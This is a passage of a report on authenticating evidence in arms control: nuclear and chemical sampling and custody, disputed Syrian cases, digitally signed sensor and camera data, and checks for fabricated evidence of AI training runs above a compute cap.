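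3. **The bags.** Inspectors take several swipes, because one of the laboratory tests destroys the cloth and a spare lets somebody repeat a disputed result. Each cloth goes into its own bag so that it can't contaminate the others. The inspectors then put the bags and paperwork into a larger one, which they carry by hand or ship securely to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Samples of nuclear material itself travel in sealed containers. All this makes it harder to swap a sample on the way.
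4. **The code.** Staff at Seibersdorf replace each label with a code that hides the country and the place. A laboratory that wants to protect an ally or incriminate a rival then doesn't know which cloth to falsify, although an unusual particle might still let it guess.
5. **The second laboratory.** IAEA analysts assign each sample to at least two laboratories, so one that makes a mistake or invents a result risks contradiction by the other. The IAEA also mixes in quality-control samples whose contents it knows, without telling the laboratories which they are.

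In 2021 the IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them. The IAEA's laboratory network includes laboratories in both Russia and the United States.

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth and measure the amounts and average composition of the uranium and plutonium in it. This takes three to four weeks. In particle analysis, they vacuum particles off the cloth and measure them one at a time, which takes a few days.

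The most important measurement is the ratio between isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in weight. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, weapons material about 90%, and the depleted uranium left over from enrichment less than 0.7%. If a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average uranium-235 content is below 0.8%. Bulk analysis measures that average, so the sample could easily be mistaken for natural uranium mixed with a little low-enriched material. Particle analysis can find the single 60% particle, which a plant licensed to make 5% fuel has no reason to contain.

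The isotope ratio identifies the uranium but not who brought it. Another country's uranium can enter a building on second-hand equipment, or a saboteur can plant it there.

### An OPCW sample, from the soil to the result

Chemical samples are typically 250 grams of soil or 250 millilitres of water. According to *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from the OPCW's laboratory, inspectors decide beforehand how many samples of each kind to take, and they start a form for each. They then split each sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two for on-site tests, and they keep five in case the director-general orders analysis elsewhere.

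The state's portion protects the state against a false finding by the inspectors. If the OPCW announced that it had found a nerve agent in soil that contained none, the state could have its own portion tested and publish the result. A guilty state could doctor its portion, but it would have no access to the five that the inspectors kept.

Seals guard against swapped containers. Before handing over a sample, inspectors confirm that its seals are intact and its paperwork is correct, and both sides sign a receipt. If a seal is broken, the receipts show who held the sample at the time.

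At least two outside laboratories then analyse the sample. The OPCW can include control samples, which a laboratory can't tell from the real ones. These show whether a laboratory misses chemicals or reports ones that aren't there. Control samples can also lead to disputes. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent, in the OPCW's samples. The OPCW answered that the laboratory had found an ingredient of BZ in a control sample that the OPCW had prepared.

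Only laboratories designated by the OPCW may receive these samples, and they must keep passing proficiency tests. In a test, the laboratory receives two sets by post, each with a sample, a control, and a blank made of the same soil or liquid without the chemical (Atas 2026). It has to work out which relevant chemicals are present, if any. A British government scientist quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* said her team has 15 days after opening the samples to report the result. The tests also cover chain of custody, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

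To pass, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. Judging by the published grades, the suspended laboratories are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. China, Russia and the United States each have two laboratories on the list, and Iran has one.

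The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories handled a particular case. Secrecy protects them from pressure, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether both laboratories belonged to allies of the accuser. In a dispute between major powers, it would help to choose one laboratory from each camp and tell both sides in confidence which were chosen.

According to the poster, the biggest challenge is impurities and false positives, here meaning reports of a banned chemical in a sample that doesn't contain it. Testing by a second laboratory catches many of these errors, but not contamination that occurred before the inspectors split the sample, because both laboratories will correctly measure the same contaminated soil.

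### When somebody else reached the site first

A chain of custody begins when the inspector picks up the sample, so it cannot show whether someone planted the sample beforehand. A planted sample would still have intact seals and complete receipts, and two honest laboratories would agree on what it contains. Inspectors can reduce the risk of planted evidence by choosing the sampling points themselves without notice, taking comparison samples from places the alleged activity should not have affected, and looking for traces that are harder to plant, such as a chemical's effects in a victim's blood.

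Three disputes about Syria show how much depends on what happened before the inspectors came.

| Case | Who took the samples | Widely accepted | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Inspectors oversaw some blood sampling abroad; rescuers, doctors and the Syrian government supplied the rest | Sarin was present | How it got there |
| Douma, 2018 | Inspectors took those at the site, starting two weeks after the attack | There was no nerve agent | Whether the chlorine compounds came from an attack, and how the gas cylinders arrived |
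| Dair Alzour, bombed in 2007 | Inspectors, nine months after the bombing | Processed uranium was present | Whether it came from the building or from Israeli missiles |

### Khan Shaykhun: samples from other people's hands

On 4 April 2017, sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town outside government control. The OPCW's fact-finding team never went there, because the director-general judged that a visit would add too little to justify the risk. The team had to decide how far to trust samples it hadn't collected, and its report, OPCW (2017), explains how it sorted them.

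- Primary evidence was first-hand testimony, and blood and tissue that hospital or forensic staff took in front of the team and that then stayed in its custody.
- Secondary evidence included samples that witnesses had collected and could support with testimony, documents, photographs or video.
- Tertiary evidence included samples without enough support, material from the internet, and information from governments.

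The first inspectors left within a day of the news. On 5 April they attended the autopsies of three victims in a neighbouring country, and on 8 April they watched hospital staff there draw blood from ten patients into vials the team had brought. All three of the dead and seven of the ten patients tested positive for sarin or a similar substance. One patient who tested negative appeared to have ordinary wounds, as one would expect if the test worked.

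Doctors in opposition territory had also collected specimens from 14 patients and passed them on. The team noticed that two of the patients had the same names as people whose blood it had seen drawn, one of whom it had asked for a sample so that it could compare the DNA. Both pairs matched, with odds of less than one in a billion that two unrelated people would match by chance, and all four samples tested positive. The team then gave more weight to the doctors' other specimens.

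This is a good way to check samples from strangers, because the doctors could not know which patients the team would find itself. It does not prove that the other 12 patients' vials were genuine. The team counted nine of those patients as exposed and left out three whose results were inconclusive.

The team relied for soil samples on the Syrian Civil Defence, a rescue organisation known as the White Helmets, which worked in opposition areas. Its sampler handed over soil from the crater nine days after the attack and explained each item in person. Two designated laboratories found sarin in the soil. The sampler had also collected five pieces of clothing from a medical centre because they were available, and four of them tested negative. Someone fabricating evidence would have had little reason to include items that tested negative.

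The Syrian government then handed over its own samples, which it said had come from an unnamed volunteer. The government's laboratory had found sarin in soil from the crater, and the OPCW's laboratory confirmed this. The Century Foundation notes that receiving broadly consistent samples from both sides of the war helped to dispel concern about the chain of custody. If one side had added sarin to its own samples afterwards, the other side's would not have matched. Sarin added to the crater itself could have contaminated both sets of samples, but it would not explain the blood test results.

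So the dispute moved from the samples to how the sarin had been released. Two witnesses presented by the Syrian government said no aircraft had appeared until late morning, and one described an explosion at a "chemical warehouse". The fact-finding team could not establish how the sarin had been released, and it had no mandate to say who was responsible. A separate UN-OPCW body did have that mandate, and it blamed the Syrian government in October 2017, according to a table in SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. Part of its case was that impurities in the sarin matched those in an ingredient from the government's stockpile. Anyone fabricating the evidence would have needed sarin made from that stockpile, or a very close copy.

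### Douma: good custody and a worse dispute

The inspectors collected the environmental samples at Douma themselves, with Syrian officials present, according to the interim report, OPCW (2018). Yet the dispute has lasted much longer than the one about Khan Shaykhun, for two reasons. First, the earliest samples date from 21 April 2018, two weeks after the attack, by which time the Syrian government and its Russian ally controlled the town. CSIS describes efforts to delay the inspectors' access. Second, the chemistry was less decisive. Chlorine gas soon disappears, and the compounds it leaves can also come from ordinary sources such as bleach, whereas sarin has no innocent use.

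The laboratories found various chlorinated organic chemicals in samples from the two places where cylinders had landed. Russia said the attack was staged and that rescuers had filmed fake victims. In March 2019 the OPCW's final report, *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use*, concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

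Leaked papers then showed that some OPCW staff had disagreed, partly over the chemicals. A draft of the interim report, which Bellingcat (2020) published, had relied on "high levels" of the chlorinated compounds. An inspector protested by email that most were present only in parts per billion, and the published version dropped the phrase. The Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), the work of a panel sympathetic to the dissenters, complained that the final report still omitted the levels, although the investigators had them. This is the critics' best point, because an outside chemist can't judge how far the compounds exceeded the normal background without the levels and comparison figures from unaffected buildings nearby. But the report's conclusion also rested on witnesses, the cylinders and the damage around them.

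The other objection supported the staging claim more directly. On about 13 May 2019 a British-based group of academics posted an engineering assessment by "Inspector A", who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW commissioned an inquiry, and its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Inspector A and a second dissenter had deliberately broken confidentiality. The OPCW also said that both had overstated their part in the investigation. These findings concern the men's conduct and access to evidence, and don't show whether the engineering assessment was right.

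The OPCW's final report answered that question with calculations by outside experts, who found the damage consistent with falling cylinders. A team that the OPCW's members had created to identify culprits then re-examined the case. Its report, OPCW (2023), lists more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. The team pursued the alternative scenarios suggested by Syria and others, found nothing concrete to support them, and named the Syrian air force as the perpetrator. The team's finding deserves more weight than the leaked assessment because the team had more evidence and addressed the staging claim directly. Still, publishing the chemical levels in 2019 would have removed one of the critics' main arguments.

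Syria also complained about custody, objecting that the team had collected blood and other samples from casualties in a neighbouring country without the knowledge of Syrian experts. The OPCW's *Response of the Technical Secretariat to Note Verbale No. 9* (2019) quotes and answers this and Syria's other comments. Letting the accused state watch the sampling protects it from planted evidence, but casualties who had fled the government might not have come forward with its officials in the room. Splitting each sample and reserving a sealed portion for the accused state would meet most of Syria's concern without exposing anyone.

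### Dair Alzour: a claim that the missiles brought the uranium

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States later said the building was a nuclear reactor, while Syria said it was an ordinary military site. IAEA inspectors took swipe samples there on 23 June 2008, and laboratories found a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium in them. Syria, which had declared no such material, said the particles came from the Israeli missiles.

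This was a sensible defence, because some weapons do contain uranium and the IAEA could test the claim. The agency compared the particles with those that uranium munitions leave behind. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009), it judged that there was a "low probability" that missiles were the source, because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match. Uranium weapons normally use depleted uranium, and officials close to the IAEA told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the particles were not depleted uranium.

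The agency also asked Israel about its munitions. Israel replied only that it "could not have been the source", which gave the inspectors nothing to check. The agency added in its September 2010 report (IAEA 2010) that aircraft were also unlikely to have scattered the particles, which makes deliberate contamination during the raid less plausible.

The rubble was the best place for Syria to prove its explanation, since missile fragments would have been there, but Syria refused to let inspectors sample the debris or the salvaged equipment. It also denied them access to three other sites, where satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon after the IAEA asked to visit. Syria may have had military secrets to protect, but its refusals count against its explanation. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council.

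In 2025 the IAEA reported natural uranium particles at one of three locations thought to be connected with the site. The 2007 raid had not hit that location, so Syria's original explanation does not cover it. By then rebels had overthrown the government, and the new authorities told the agency they had no information to explain the particles, according to The New Arab. They let inspectors take more samples. Ynet's *UN finds uranium traces at Syria nuclear site destroyed by Israel* notes that the traces do not confirm a reactor. They are consistent with one fueled by natural uranium, but they could also come from other work with uranium.

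### What AI changes

AI does little to make physical samples easier to forge, because a forger still has to obtain the material and plant it before inspectors choose where to swipe. A tiny amount is enough, since the tests detect traces, but it has to match the isotopes or impurities of the accused state's own material, and the forger has to reach a site that the state usually guards. A language model might explain what a convincing sample should contain, but a state that can obtain nerve agent or enriched uranium already employs people who know this.

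The records around a sample are easier to fake than the sample itself. At Khan Shaykhun the team received 415 photographs, 178 videos and 699 pages of records. Under its ranking, documents and pictures could help raise a sample it had been handed from tertiary to secondary evidence. The team copied the files in a way meant to preserve their metadata, but its report states that it did no forensic analysis of that metadata. Skipping that analysis was a small risk in 2017, when a forger would have had to stage or edit hundreds of consistent pictures. An image generator can now produce a picture of gloved hands scooping soil beside a crater, and a language model can write matching patient files for a whole ward.

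An inspectorate that has to accept samples from others should therefore give less weight to the accompanying pictures and more to checks that an AI generator can't satisfy, such as the DNA comparison. Inspectors can also question the sampler in person about items chosen at random and ask for the phone or camera that took the pictures. The team could have done this with the White Helmets' sampler, but not with the unnamed volunteer who collected the Syrian government's samples.

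A laboratory report that arrives without any of the sample deserves little weight, however complete it looks, because an AI model can now imitate its format and invent plausible readings. When the Syrian government supplied its laboratory's report on the Khan Shaykhun samples, with the instrument readings, the OPCW retested the samples instead of relying on the report.

Someone could also forge a designated laboratory's report and leak it to the press. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories took part, so it could not easily rebut the fake by publishing the list. It could reanalyse a sealed portion of the sample if it had kept one, or show that the real report carried a digital signature, which the next section explains. A signature on an inspectorate's own records does not authenticate photographs or patient files from outside sources.

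## Signing sensor data so that neither side can forge it

Some agreements rely on instruments that run for years in the monitored state without an inspector present. That state could alter the data, and the government receiving it could forge data showing a violation. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Seismometers inside each country would detect explosions by recording ground tremors.

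### Three demands on one seismometer

Simmons called the state with the instrument on its soil the host, and the state receiving the data the monitor. Suppose the host is the Soviet Union and the monitor is the United States. The Soviet Union will not let data leave the country if it can't read it, because the instrument might be sending military secrets along with the seismic readings. The United States wants to know that nobody altered the data on the way. If the United States accuses the Soviet Union of a secret test and the Soviet Union denies it, other governments need some way to tell which of them is lying.

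Tampering with a buried seismometer would be hard. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes seismometers in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete, where they would probably detect any attempt to reach them. Tampering with the data after they leave the hole would be easier.

One protection is a code that depends on a secret key shared by the instrument and the monitor. In an example from Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), the instrument adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits with the key. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. If the host alters the encrypted message without the key, the decrypted result is effectively random and has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros.

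But the host needs the key to read the messages, and with the key it could forge them. Simmons's partial solution was to use a new key for each message and give the host the old one afterwards, so the host could read each message only after it had left its territory. The monitor still has each key from the start, so it could invent a record of an explosion, encrypt it correctly and accuse the host. A guilty host could also dismiss a genuine record as an invention, and no third country could prove otherwise.

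The instrument signs each message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature but can't produce one. The host can then read and check every message before passing it on, and the monitor doesn't need to hold any secret.

Signing the data works only if nobody kept a copy of the secret key. Anderson points out that either side could also disown a signed message by claiming that the official who generated the key had defected. The designers therefore wanted the instrument to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Even then, the builder might have hidden something inside that would let it work out the key, such as a random-number generator whose output it could predict.

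Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed a chain of authentication channels, one from each party. In effect, each party adds its own signing unit, and a record counts as genuine only if all the signatures are valid. Each government has to trust only the unit it contributed, and a forgery would require all the parties to collude.

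It helps if the third country also contributes a unit. With only two units, a host could leak its own key on purpose and then claim that the monitor had forged everything since.

| Arrangement | Who could forge a record | Could a third country settle a quarrel? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key shared by instrument and monitor | The monitor, and the host if it gets the key in time | No |
| Signature with a key that the monitor made | The monitor, if it kept a copy | No |
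| Signature with a key made inside the sealed instrument | The builder, if it rigged the instrument | Only if it trusts the builder |
| One signing unit from each party, including the third country | All the parties together | Yes |

### Messages hidden in a signature

A signature can also leak secrets. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Under the plan, as Anderson describes it, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed report of only whether a missile was there.

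Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A rigged sensor could try random numbers until ten agreed binary digits of the signature matched its silo's number. Ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 silos, and finding a match would take about 1,000 tries on average. The Americans would find nothing wrong with the message or the signature. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel. One remedy is a method that allows only one valid signature per message.

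The United States never used the scheme. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that Simmons blamed its cost rather than the flaw he had found. The flaw also matters for forgery, because a rigged device could use a subliminal channel to leak its secret key to its maker a few digits at a time, and the maker could then sign invented data.

### Hashing and time-stamping

An instrument usually signs a hash of its data, a short number computed from the data that changes if any part of the data changes. A toy version starts with 0 and, for each reading, multiplies the running number by 7, adds the reading and keeps the last three digits. The readings 12, 7, 31 and 8 give 12, 91, 668 and 684 in turn, so the hash is 684.

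Starting the next calculation from 684 instead of 0 links the records. The table shows what happens if somebody later changes the 31 to 13.

| Record | Readings | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 12, 7, 31, 8 | 684 | 558 |
| 10:01 | 9, 4, 15, 6 | 678 | 152 |

Because the forger changed one reading in the first record, the hashes of that record and every later one are now wrong. Anyone who wrote down a later hash can detect the change. The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could soon find other readings that also give 684. A real hash such as SHA-256 has 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

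To get a time-stamp, the instrument's operator sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the data. Its stamp proves that the data existed by that time, but the data could be much older. Russia's MH17 pictures were older than the ministry said, so a stamp obtained on 17 July 2014 would have been valid on a picture from early June.

To rule out old data, the inspectorate can issue an unpredictable number each day, which the sealed instrument includes in what it signs. A record containing that number can't have been signed before the number was issued. Combined with a check on the latest possible signing time, this shows that the record was signed between two known moments.

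### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members. With a shared key, any member able to check the data could also forge them.

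Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations work:

1. A security token, a small device that holds keys, generates the key pair. The operator sends the public key to the organisation, which issues a certificate linking it to the station.
2. The station signs each frame, a short stretch of data, and sends the signature with it.
3. The data centre in Vienna and the members' own centres check the signatures. Vienna does not use frames that fail the check to detect events.
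4. A switch on the locked vault or cabinet reports any opening, and the station sends that report along with the data.
5. The station also checks signatures on commands sent to it. Otherwise an outsider could change its calibration or its keys.
6. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with those of other stations.

The signatures use ECDSA, which can carry hidden messages. This probably matters less here than in the silo scheme, because the stations' data isn't secret from the members. The remaining risk is that a rigged device leaks its key.

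Deciding who should create the keys seems to have been the hardest part. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes an unnamed organisation that collects "environmental information" from underground and undersea sensors. The details fit the CTBTO closely. The organisation required that no single person control any part of the system on which trust depended. A team created each key on site and signed the message that sent the public key to headquarters, where several people had to approve the certificate.

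The designers had considered splitting a signing key mathematically, so that a minimum number of members would have to cooperate to use it. They dropped the idea because no practical version existed for the signature method that many governments preferred. Researchers had also found weaknesses in some split-key systems that let a small group forge a signature. Human approval was clumsier, and users who didn't understand the system thought the burden outweighed the benefit.

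In April 2026 the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught station staff to generate key pairs and install certificates themselves. States nominate the participants, so a host's staff may be creating the key used to sign data about the host. The security token should stop them from copying the key, but an examiner in a dispute should still ask who was present when it was made.

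Signatures can't make a station keep transmitting. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion during a Russian missile test near Nyonoksa, several Russian monitoring stations that detect radioactive particles and gas stopped sending data. A senior Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. Everyone could see the gap, which is useful evidence, but it did not show what the stations would have recorded.

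Inspectors at a suspected test site would have a similar choice for data from their tablets. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, suggest fast shared-key codes for routine data and signatures for "critical evidence". But nobody knows when the data is collected which readings will become critical. If a routine reading becomes critical, the accused state can argue that someone who held the shared key invented it.

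### IAEA cameras and seals

The IAEA uses the same approach at nuclear sites, where its current surveillance cameras sign and encrypt pictures inside a housing built to reveal tampering. Encryption protects the site's secrets from outsiders, but it also prevents a host without the key from reading what the camera sends, an arrangement Simmons's host would refuse.

The agency's seals show whether somebody has opened a container or a door. The traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph the scratches inside the cap before issuing it, then compare the scratches with the photograph when an inspector brings it back. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and logs the time whenever the light stops.

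These devices are secure only if a determined opponent cannot open and reclose their housings unnoticed, which is not a safe assumption. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), by specialists who look for weaknesses in security devices, reports that they frequently find nuclear safeguards measures that look more protective than they are.

Signatures cannot recover lost images, as a case in Iran showed. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. The agency found that one had been destroyed and that its memory unit was missing.

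Iran also suggested that saboteurs might have exploited the cameras. In December the agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera, with inspectors present, before it installed new ones. This was a sensible concession, because a host that cannot examine a device can later blame it for problems it didn't cause. The same week, the director general, Rafael Grossi, showed a camera to journalists in Vienna.

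### Who builds the warhead instrument

The same distrust is harder to resolve when inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead. They can measure its radiation, but the full measurement reveals design secrets. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed system that analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light.

If the host builds the system, the inspectors will wonder whether a hidden switch turns the light green for a dummy. If the inspectors build it, the host will suspect that it stores the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Joint construction helps, but each side still has to check components it did not make.

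Anderson describes a remedy proposed for the test-ban instruments, in which one side builds several copies and the other dismantles some. Suppose the host builds ten, and the inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigged one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it, and if it rigged two or more, they will certainly dismantle at least one. The remedy works only if the inspectors would recognise the tampering, which could be a few extra transistors in a chip. The host will also refuse to let them take away the copy that measured a warhead, since it may still hold secret information about the warhead.

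Inspectors may be able to test an instrument without opening it. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists a January 2026 paper on using differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in gamma-ray detectors. In such tests, an examiner feeds many unusual inputs to two devices that should behave alike and looks for differences. The method should catch a crude alteration, but it could easily miss a switch that responds only to one secret signal.

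### Content credentials for cameras and satellites

Commercial cameras now sign pictures too. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its content credentials are signed records attached to a file, each containing a hash of the picture and the name of the device or program that made it. Editing software adds its own record, which refers to the earlier one, so a viewer can see what happened to the picture between camera and publication.

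Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023, and Sony, Canon and Nikon followed. Since 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed every picture taken with their built-in camera app. Google gives each picture its own key so that nobody can use the signatures to link pictures from one phone, which could protect a whistleblower. But as Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS noted, most phones still don't sign pictures. Posting a picture or taking a screenshot also often removes the credentials, so a missing credential isn't evidence of forgery.

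Camera makers have failed to prevent such forgery. In 2010 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted the key that Canon cameras used to mark pictures as original, and produced a fake photograph of an astronaut with a Soviet flag on the Moon that passed Canon's verification. Canon's system used a shared key, as in Simmons's first scheme, so anyone who extracted the key from a camera could forge pictures. ElcomSoft broke Nikon's system the following year.

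Nikon failed again in 2025, just after adding content credentials to its Z6III camera. A user, Adam Horshack, found that the multiple-exposure function would sign a picture the camera had not taken, and he used it to sign an AI-generated image. In September Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof of authenticity. The mathematics of the signature was sound, but the camera signed what its own software gave it without checking whether the picture had just come from the sensor.

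A satellite could sign a picture before sending it down, but the operator then corrects distortion and colour. These corrections change almost every pixel, so the picture no longer matches the signed hash. The operator can sign a record of the corrections, and a buyer who doubts them can ask for the raw file.

A signature adds much less when the accuser owns the satellite. Russia's defence ministry could have signed its MH17 slides with its own key, but that would have proved only that the slides came from the ministry. Commercial cameras also fall short of Simmons's conditions, because the manufacturer controls the certificates and the photographer has the camera. Anyone assessing a signed picture should first ask whether somebody with an interest in the dispute could have used the key.

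### What the sensor saw

Simmons writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the purpose of authenticating information is to verify who originated it and that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it since. Neither check shows whether the information was true when it was recorded. A camera that signs its images will also sign a photograph of a screen. Sony has added a depth measurement to some cameras to detect flat subjects, but it cannot detect that somebody parked a real missile launcher in a field for the photograph.

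An accused state can also mislead inspectors without tampering with the instrument. It could put a picture of an undisturbed storage hall in front of a surveillance camera, or explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. A seismometer would then sign an accurate record of weak tremors.

Signatures may make staged evidence more persuasive, because an official who hears that a picture is "cryptographically verified" may assume the event happened. The test-ban network's sixth check, comparing stations, addresses staging because a state that fools the instrument on its own territory still has to explain what seismometers in other countries recorded.

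## Fabricated evidence of prohibited AI training

A signed record is useful only if an instrument was there to make it, and no treaty has put monitoring devices in AI data centres. If states agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, and one state accused another of secretly exceeding it, the accuser might offer stolen messages, an engineer's testimony, satellite images, shipping papers, electricity data, a training log, a copy of the model or readings from monitoring devices. Someone could fake any of these, but most would still have to be consistent with the tens of thousands of chips and the matching power supply that a run of that size needs.

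### How this differs from a nuclear charge

A training run leaves no residue like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors collect from walls. Once it ends, the owner can wipe the chips and use them for something else the next day.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and the paper finds no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. In one of its examples, the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but there was a physical difference to look for because they carried different warheads. Two AI models, one trained with half the permitted computation and the other with twice the permitted amount, can be files of the same size that differ only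 in the numbers inside. No established test can determine from those numbers how many FLOP produced them.

Files are also easy to copy, unlike a sealed soil sample. A thief who copies a model or a log leaves the original in place, and a forger can alter a copy and present it as the original. Having a file is therefore weak evidence of who created it.

The third difference is secrecy. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium particle without learning how the centrifuges work, but an AI developer may have to reveal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code to show what its chips computed. Those are what its rivals would most like to steal.

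### The chips and power behind 10²⁶ FLOP

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in a real run fall short of their peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If they average 40% of peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

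Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip. Adding a generous 40% for cooling and supporting equipment gives 1.4 kW per chip, so 29,000 chips would draw about 40 MW. The 40% and the 1.4 kW are assumptions for which this report cites no published measurement, so a checker should use figures for the actual site wherever possible.

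Now suppose the accuser's log shows the whole run finishing in 30 days at a site with a 20 MW supply. That supply can power about 14,300 chips at 1.4 kW each, which would do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The run in the log would need almost seven times as much computation. The table repeats the calculation with assumptions that favour the accuser.

| Assumptions for each chip | Chips for a 100-day run | Power for that run | Most a 20 MW site could do in 30 days | Log's claim, compared with that |
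|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of peak speed, 1.4 kW | 28,900 | 40 MW | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.8 times as much |
| 40% of peak speed, 1 kW | 28,900 | 29 MW | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.8 times as much |
| Peak speed, 1 kW | 11,600 | 12 MW | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 times as much |

The last row uses only published figures, and the amount in the log is still nearly twice what was possible. The true gap is larger because no real run keeps its chips at peak speed for a month.

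A log that passes this check may still be false. The figure for the site's power supply has to come from somebody other than the accuser. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the checker must repeat the calculation for the chips named in the log. If the accuser replies that several sites shared the work, the checker can test that claim in the same way against each site's power supply.

### Eight items and their checks

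| Item | Who could fake it | What it must agree with | Check most likely to expose a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | An intelligence service, or a thief who adds to a real archive | Staff, sites and dates in records the source did not supply | Original message files with mail-server signatures |
| An insider's account | A fabricator, or a group that coached one | Unpublished events at the site | Separate interviews with colleagues |
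| Images of a data centre | The accuser, or anyone with an image generator | Cooling equipment that suits the claimed power | A second image from another operator |
| Chip shipment records | Officials, exporters, dealers or smugglers | Serial numbers, payments and the other country's customs records | Finding the listed chips |
| Electricity data | Anyone who holds or steals the utility's data, including the accused | The site's grid connection and its heat in thermal images | Converting the energy into FLOP |
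| Training log | Anyone who has seen a real one | Power supply and chip delivery dates | The calculation above |
| Model said to be the product | Any capable developer, or anyone with a copy of an older model | Records from the chips that supposedly trained it | Comparison with models that existed before the alleged run |
| Readings from monitoring devices | Whoever built the device or holds its key | Readings from devices of another kind | Taking the device apart |

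### Messages and insiders

Stolen messages have the weaknesses of any leaked document, including false pages mixed with real ones, and a convincing tone should count for little. Specific details are more useful. If a message gives a site, a start date and a number of chips, an examiner can use them in the calculation. If a long set of messages about a training run never mentions such details, it resembles the KGB forgeries whose vague claims fed existing suspicions.

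The steps for vetting a source like Curveball also apply to an AI engineer, and a large training run has many possible witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 by Meta for Llama 3, and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. A genuine insider should be able to name many colleagues for inspectors to interview.

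This test may become weaker. A state could limit a secret run to a small group of vetted people kept under surveillance, and the paper predicts that developers will need fewer people as AI systems take over engineering work. A secret run would probably still need people to build and maintain the data centre. They may know nothing about the model, but they can say when the chips arrived and when the cooling came on, and a fabricator could get those dates wrong.

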